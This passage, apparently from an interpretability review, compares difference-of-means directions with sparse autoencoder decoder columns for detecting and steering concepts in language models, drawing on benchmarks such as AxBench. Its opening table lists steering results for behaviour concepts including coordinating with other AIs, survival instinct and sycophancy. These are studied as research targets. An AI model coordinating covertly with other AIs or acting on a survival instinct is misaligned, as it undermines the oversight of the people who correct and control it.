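|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 40.5 |
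| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 29 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 26 | 22.5 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 22 | 19 |
| Short-term reward | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Accepting correction | 14 | 18 | 13.5 |

The settings kept 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 latents. Averaged over all concepts and settings, the increase was 22 points with denoising and 20 without, which is too small a difference to show that denoising brings the vector closer to the intended feature. Zhao, Wu and colleagues emphasise the best setting, which beat the original for five of the six concepts. But choosing the best of four after seeing the results favours the denoised vectors, and with 50 answers, each answer is worth 2 points.

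This method reduces sampling noise by dropping the thousands of latents that differ slightly between the groups by chance in a finite sample. It doesn't remove a feature that really occurs more often with the label, because that feature will have a large Δ*z*. If most sycophantic answers in the dataset were also wrong, for example, the latents for wrong answers would stay in the vector. Keeping the whole error difference also preserves any unwanted features that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

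In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) looked for properties such as a speaker's first language inside networks that grade spoken English. Instead of taking averages, they fitted a linear classifier to the latent values and multiplied its weights by the decoder columns to get a direction in the original layer. The latents made concepts easier to separate, but the grade was less sensitive to the resulting directions than to those fitted on the activations themselves.

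The mapping may be part of the reason. A classifier's weights are used to detect a concept from the latents, whereas decoder columns give what each latent adds to the reconstruction. Multiplying the columns by the classifier's weights generally gives neither the best direction for detecting the concept nor the average change that goes with it. Multiplying them by Δ*z* instead would give the difference of means, apart from the reconstruction error.

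### Two explanations for a low cosine

When no column is close to a difference of means, the label may cover several features that the network represents separately, in which case the columns could all be correct. Or the network may have a single feature that the sparse autoencoder split up or failed to learn. Either would produce many moderate values of Δ*z* and a low best cosine, so the cosine can't distinguish them.

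For refusal, there is evidence for both. When Yeo and colleagues multiplied the harm latents' values by −3, the refusal latents' activity fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to 100 times as many randomly chosen latents reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This fits the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal that Zhao, Huang and colleagues found, and suggests that the harmfulness feature helps to trigger the refusal feature. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes several geometrically distinct refusal directions, which differ mainly in how they make the model refuse.

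The results of Kissane and colleagues suggest that the sparse autoencoder was responsible for the poor match. They changed only the autoencoder's training data, keeping the model, the prompts and the difference of means the same, and got a much better match. A mixed label can't explain that improvement, but it could still explain why the match remained imperfect, because even the chat-trained autoencoder had several latents with large changes.

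A few further measurements would help to separate the explanations:

- **The size of Δ*e*.** If it makes up much of the difference of means, the sparse autoencoder has failed to reconstruct part of what distinguishes the groups. None of the columns can then be a full match.
- **Differences within subsets.** Suppose one latent fires on harmful questions about chemistry and another on harmful questions about hacking. We can compare harmful with harmless chemistry questions, and harmful with harmless hacking questions. If the two differences of means point the same way, the network probably has one harm feature that the sparse autoencoder split by topic. If they don't, the label covers at least two features.
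- **Agreement between pairs.** *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the average difference. Low agreement can mean that different pairs involve different features, although it can also come from noise. High agreement can't rule out a mixture that is the same in every pair.
- **Retraining the sparse autoencoder.** If a close match appears with another width, dataset or random seed, the original dictionary was at least partly to blame.

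An experiment in which the correct direction is known would be more decisive. A researcher could add the same vector to a random half of a model's activations, label those activations, and train a sparse autoencoder on the whole set. With enough data, the difference of means would recover the added vector almost exactly, so a low cosine with the best-matching column would mean that the autoencoder had failed to recover the vector. This test would be easier than one using refusal or sycophancy, however, because the added vector would be independent of everything else in the text.

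## Whether the two directions detect and steer alike

Researchers use a feature direction either to read a property from activations or to change what the model does. Two directions can perform differently in both uses despite a high cosine similarity, or equally well despite a low one.

Suppose *u* is a difference of means scaled to unit length, and *n* is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Activations vary independently along the two directions, with a standard deviation ten times as large along *n* as along *u*. A weight column equal to 0.95*u* + 0.31*n* has a cosine of 0.95 with *u*, but readings along the column mostly reflect *n*, and their correlation with readings along *u* is only 0.29.

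Suppose a layer outputs three numbers, and the third is the same for every input. Projecting onto (1, 0, 0) ranks the inputs in the same order as projecting onto (1, 0, 5), although the two vectors have a cosine of only 0.20. If later layers don't use the third number, adding either vector to the layer's output also has the same effect on the network's output.

We can instead compare the directions by what they do. For detection, we ask whether they sort the same inputs. The correlation between the readings along *u* and *v* is

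*u*ᵀ*Sv* / √(*u*ᵀ*Su* × *v*ᵀ*Sv*),

where *S* is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is a cosine that gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more. For steering, we ask whether adding or removing the two directions changes the output in the same way. The effect of a small push on any output score is the dot product of the push with that score's gradient, so the answer depends on the later layers as well as the angle. Larger pushes require an experiment.

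Published studies usually score each direction separately, against labels or a judge's ratings, and rarely compare the two directly. Two detectors that are each right on 90% of inputs could make identical errors or disagree on 20% of inputs, so equal scores don't show that they respond to the same thing.

### A benchmark built from latent descriptions

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (2025), in which Wu, Arora and colleagues tested several methods at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer they used 500 concepts, each a short description of a latent in a public sparse autoencoder for that model. A language model had written these descriptions based on texts that make the latents fire. They then had a language model write texts with and without each concept.

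They computed the difference of means from these labelled texts. For the sparse autoencoder, they used the latent whose description had supplied the concept. In a second version, they chose the latent that best separated the labelled training texts.

The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, the model answers instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then gives each answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

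| Method | Detection, average | Steering, 2B layer 10 | Steering, 2B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Latent matched by description | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
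| Latent matched by labels | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Using labels to choose the latent closed nine tenths of the detection gap between the sparse autoencoder and the difference of means, so most of the gap came from the benchmark's choice of latent.

The firing threshold could explain some of the rest. Suppose projecting onto a latent's encoder vector ranks every text correctly, but only 60% of the texts with the concept exceed the threshold, and none of the texts without it do. The latent's activation is then zero on the remaining 40%, so they tie with all the texts without the concept. The detection score falls from 1 to 0.8, although the direction is the same.

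The latents chosen with labels detected concepts better than the ones matched by description but steered no better. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. We would expect this if detection depends on a good reading direction and steering on a good writing direction. Detection uses a latent's encoder vector, so only the steering scores test its decoder column.

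The difference of means scored higher on steering than the described latent in all four settings, by 0.12 to 0.13 at the earlier layer of each model but only 0.02 to 0.03 at the later one.

The benchmark takes its concepts from descriptions of the latents, which puts the latents at a disadvantage. If a description is wrong, the generated texts still contain the described concept, so the difference of means can capture it, but the latent is tested on something it doesn't represent. Even an accurate description covers only what makes a latent fire, which may differ from what the latent does to the output. On the other hand, each concept comes from a latent that is supposed to represent it, an advantage the sparse autoencoder wouldn't have if a researcher chose the concept.

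### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many latents steer badly because researchers choose them by what activates them. They list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder column promotes most. The latent's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. To get its output score, they amplify the latent while the model continues a neutral phrase such as "In my experience," and measure how likely the top-ranked token from the list becomes.

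In a random sample of 100 latents from each layer of the two Gemma models, high input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 fires on words such as "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but steering with it makes the model repeat "school". A latent for hair in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it makes the model write fluent sentences about hair.

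Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents above a minimum output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.322 | 0.158 |

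The selected latents scored about three times as high as those in *AxBench*, but selection explains only part of the increase. Arad and colleagues also used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they copied the difference-of-means scores from *AxBench*. Within their own runs, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase over *AxBench* appeared without the filter.

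A stricter filter also removes concepts from the test, because each concept is paired with one latent. The average then covers only concepts whose latents clearly affect the output, whereas the score for the difference of means covers every concept. To compare the methods fairly, we would need the same judge to score the difference of means on just the remaining concepts.

The output score may not be the best way to select latents. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence about the next token. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over selection by output score. Both methods chose from the same columns, so a low steering score may reflect the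 choice of column more than the quality of the dictionary.

Wang and colleagues also measured whether more interpretable autoencoders steer better. Their interpretability score is how accurately a language model can predict, from a latent's description, which texts activate it. Before they selected latents, the score's rank correlation with the steering score was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so if we pick two of the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and close to zero or slightly negative among the least sparse. It also fell to about zero after they selected latents for their effect on confidence. These figures compare whole autoencoders, so we can't infer from them whether the clearest latents within one autoencoder steer best.

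Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the steering test but replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels. They used tags, such as "baseball", that people attach to their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and matched each tag with latents that fire often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, did in *AxBench*. LoRA scored 0.60 and 0.58 in *AxBench*, far above the difference of means. The pipeline also dropped latents with very low output scores, but skipping that step made little difference. Better labels can therefore improve steering even without selecting latents for their effects.

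The new labels may also have made the task easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each latent and didn't test a difference of means on the tags. They also couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its sparse autoencoders. The judge adds some noise too. When a "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge scored the output 0 on whether it included the concept.

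A difference of means combines many columns, but adding latents does not always improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* finds that steering on three tasks does not steadily improve as the number of top-ranked latents grows, whichever ranking method it uses. Beyond a certain number, the added latents have little effect or push the model the wrong way.

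### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each question, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. These latents have the largest values of Δ*z*, the coefficients that express a difference of means as a sum of decoder columns, so this method and difference of means both start by subtracting one class's averages from the other's.

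Kantamneni and colleagues compared these probes with five methods that use the activations directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They didn't test the difference of means, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. But it detected concepts about as well as a linear probe in *AxBench*, so it might have done about as well as logistic regression here.

To imitate how a researcher would choose a method, the team picked the one that did best on validation data, first without sparse-autoencoder probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, the sparse-autoencoder probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. These probes gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than logistic regression when some training labels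 were wrong.

When the probes used only the last token's activation, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, this rose to 19.6% when the probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use every token.

One latent fires on the phrase "living room" and detected it in English text with a score of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, the score dropped to 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase. From the English texts alone, we couldn't have told whether the latent represented the concept or the English words for it.

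Bad labels can also make the worse method look better. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. On the sentences with contradicted labels, the latent matched the majority verdict more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. These errors are probably not random, so a difference of means computed from the same labels would reflect them too.

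The logistic regression probes in *SynthSAEBench* also outperformed the best latents. The probes' average ranking score was 0.9999, so a linear probe could recover almost all of the features tested. Even when latents detect concepts well, their scores are weak evidence about their columns, because Korznikov and colleagues got similar scores with random columns.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests a detector closer to the difference of means, which uses cosine similarity to compare an activation with the average of each class. The paper also tests linear probes, sparse-autoencoder probes and probes that learn which tokens to weight. The sparse-autoencoder probes again select latents by differences in averages.

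According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a label that depends linearly on the features may not be linearly separable in the activations if the layer has more features than dimensions. A linear detector can then work on the combinations of features in its training data but fail on others.

The toy layer with French, dog and question 120 degrees apart shows how a difference of means and a weight column can give different readings on a new combination of features. Suppose the training data contain only French statements about dogs, with the activation (0.5, 0.87), and English questions about dogs, with the activation (−1, 0). The difference of means for "French" is (1.5, 0.87), which has a cosine of 0.87 with the French column. Both directions separate the two groups perfectly. A French question that doesn't mention a dog has the activation (0.5, −0.87). Its reading on the French column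 is the same as that of the French statements about dogs, but its reading on the difference of means is 0, halfway between the two groups.

### Whether the model treats the directions as special

The two directions may detect or steer differently because they pick out different features, but also because of the labels, the threshold or the choice of latent. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids some of these problems by measuring how the model responds to small pushes along each direction, without scoring the output against a label.

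A network that computes with overlapping features has to suppress interference between them while keeping the real signals. It should therefore respond more readily to a push along one feature than to an equally large push split between two.

To test this, the researchers rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far the activation moved in the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect. The researchers recorded the size of rotation at which the response passed a threshold, first for each of two directions alone and then for mixtures of them. They fitted the results with

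(*a*/*A*)ᵖ + (*b*/*B*)ᵖ = 1.

Here *a* and *b* are the parts of a mixed push along the two directions, and *A* and *B* are the pushes needed along each direction alone. If *p* is 2, a mixed push works as well as a push along a pure direction. If *p* is greater than 2, a mixed push has to be larger, so the pure directions are special to the model. The last column of the table converts *p* into the extra push that an even mixture needs when *A* and *B* are equal.

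| Directions | Average *p* | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| Decoder columns | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| Directions optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Differences between random inputs | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 1% |
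| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The 33 concepts used for the differences of means were natural languages, programming languages and properties such as gender and tense. The most demanding control applied the same subtraction to randomly paired inputs. The resulting vectors also tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, but they don't represent a shared concept. Their *p* was close to 2. When the researchers gradually rotated the differences of means towards random directions, *p* fell towards 2. The result for differences of means held in five other language models, but the researchers tested decoder columns only in Gemma-2-9B.

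So both kinds of direction appear to be special to the model, though the effect is small. This doesn't mean the two methods find the same directions. The 33 decoder columns belonged to the latents most active on ordinary web text, and the researchers didn't match them to the 33 concepts. A model with thousands of features could have thousands of special directions. Two rough estimates of the same feature could also both score above 2 while being far apart, because *p* falls gradually with rotation.

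A *p* above 2 doesn't prove that a direction is a feature either. When the researchers searched for directions with the highest *p*, their preliminary results included some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The model's resistance to small pushes might also have a cause other than error correction.

The fitted *p* also doesn't measure how strongly the model responds to each direction, because the formula divides by *A* and *B*. Earlier, preliminary experiments on three language models measured this response directly. A difference of means between English and Mandarin prompts changed later activations after a much smaller rotation than decoder columns did. The columns behaved much like random directions, even when their latents fired strongly on Mandarin text. This may be because each column carries only a small part of the difference between the two languages.

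The mixture test can't show whether a difference of means and its matching column are the same feature, because it requires two nearly perpendicular directions. The researchers excluded pairs of differences of means with a cosine of 0.1 or more. A modified test could start from the difference of means and rotate gradually towards the matching column, measuring the model's sensitivity along the way. If the two directions represent separate features, sensitivity should dip between them, as it does for other mixtures. If both are imperfect estimates of one feature, sensitivity shouldn't dip and might even peak between them.
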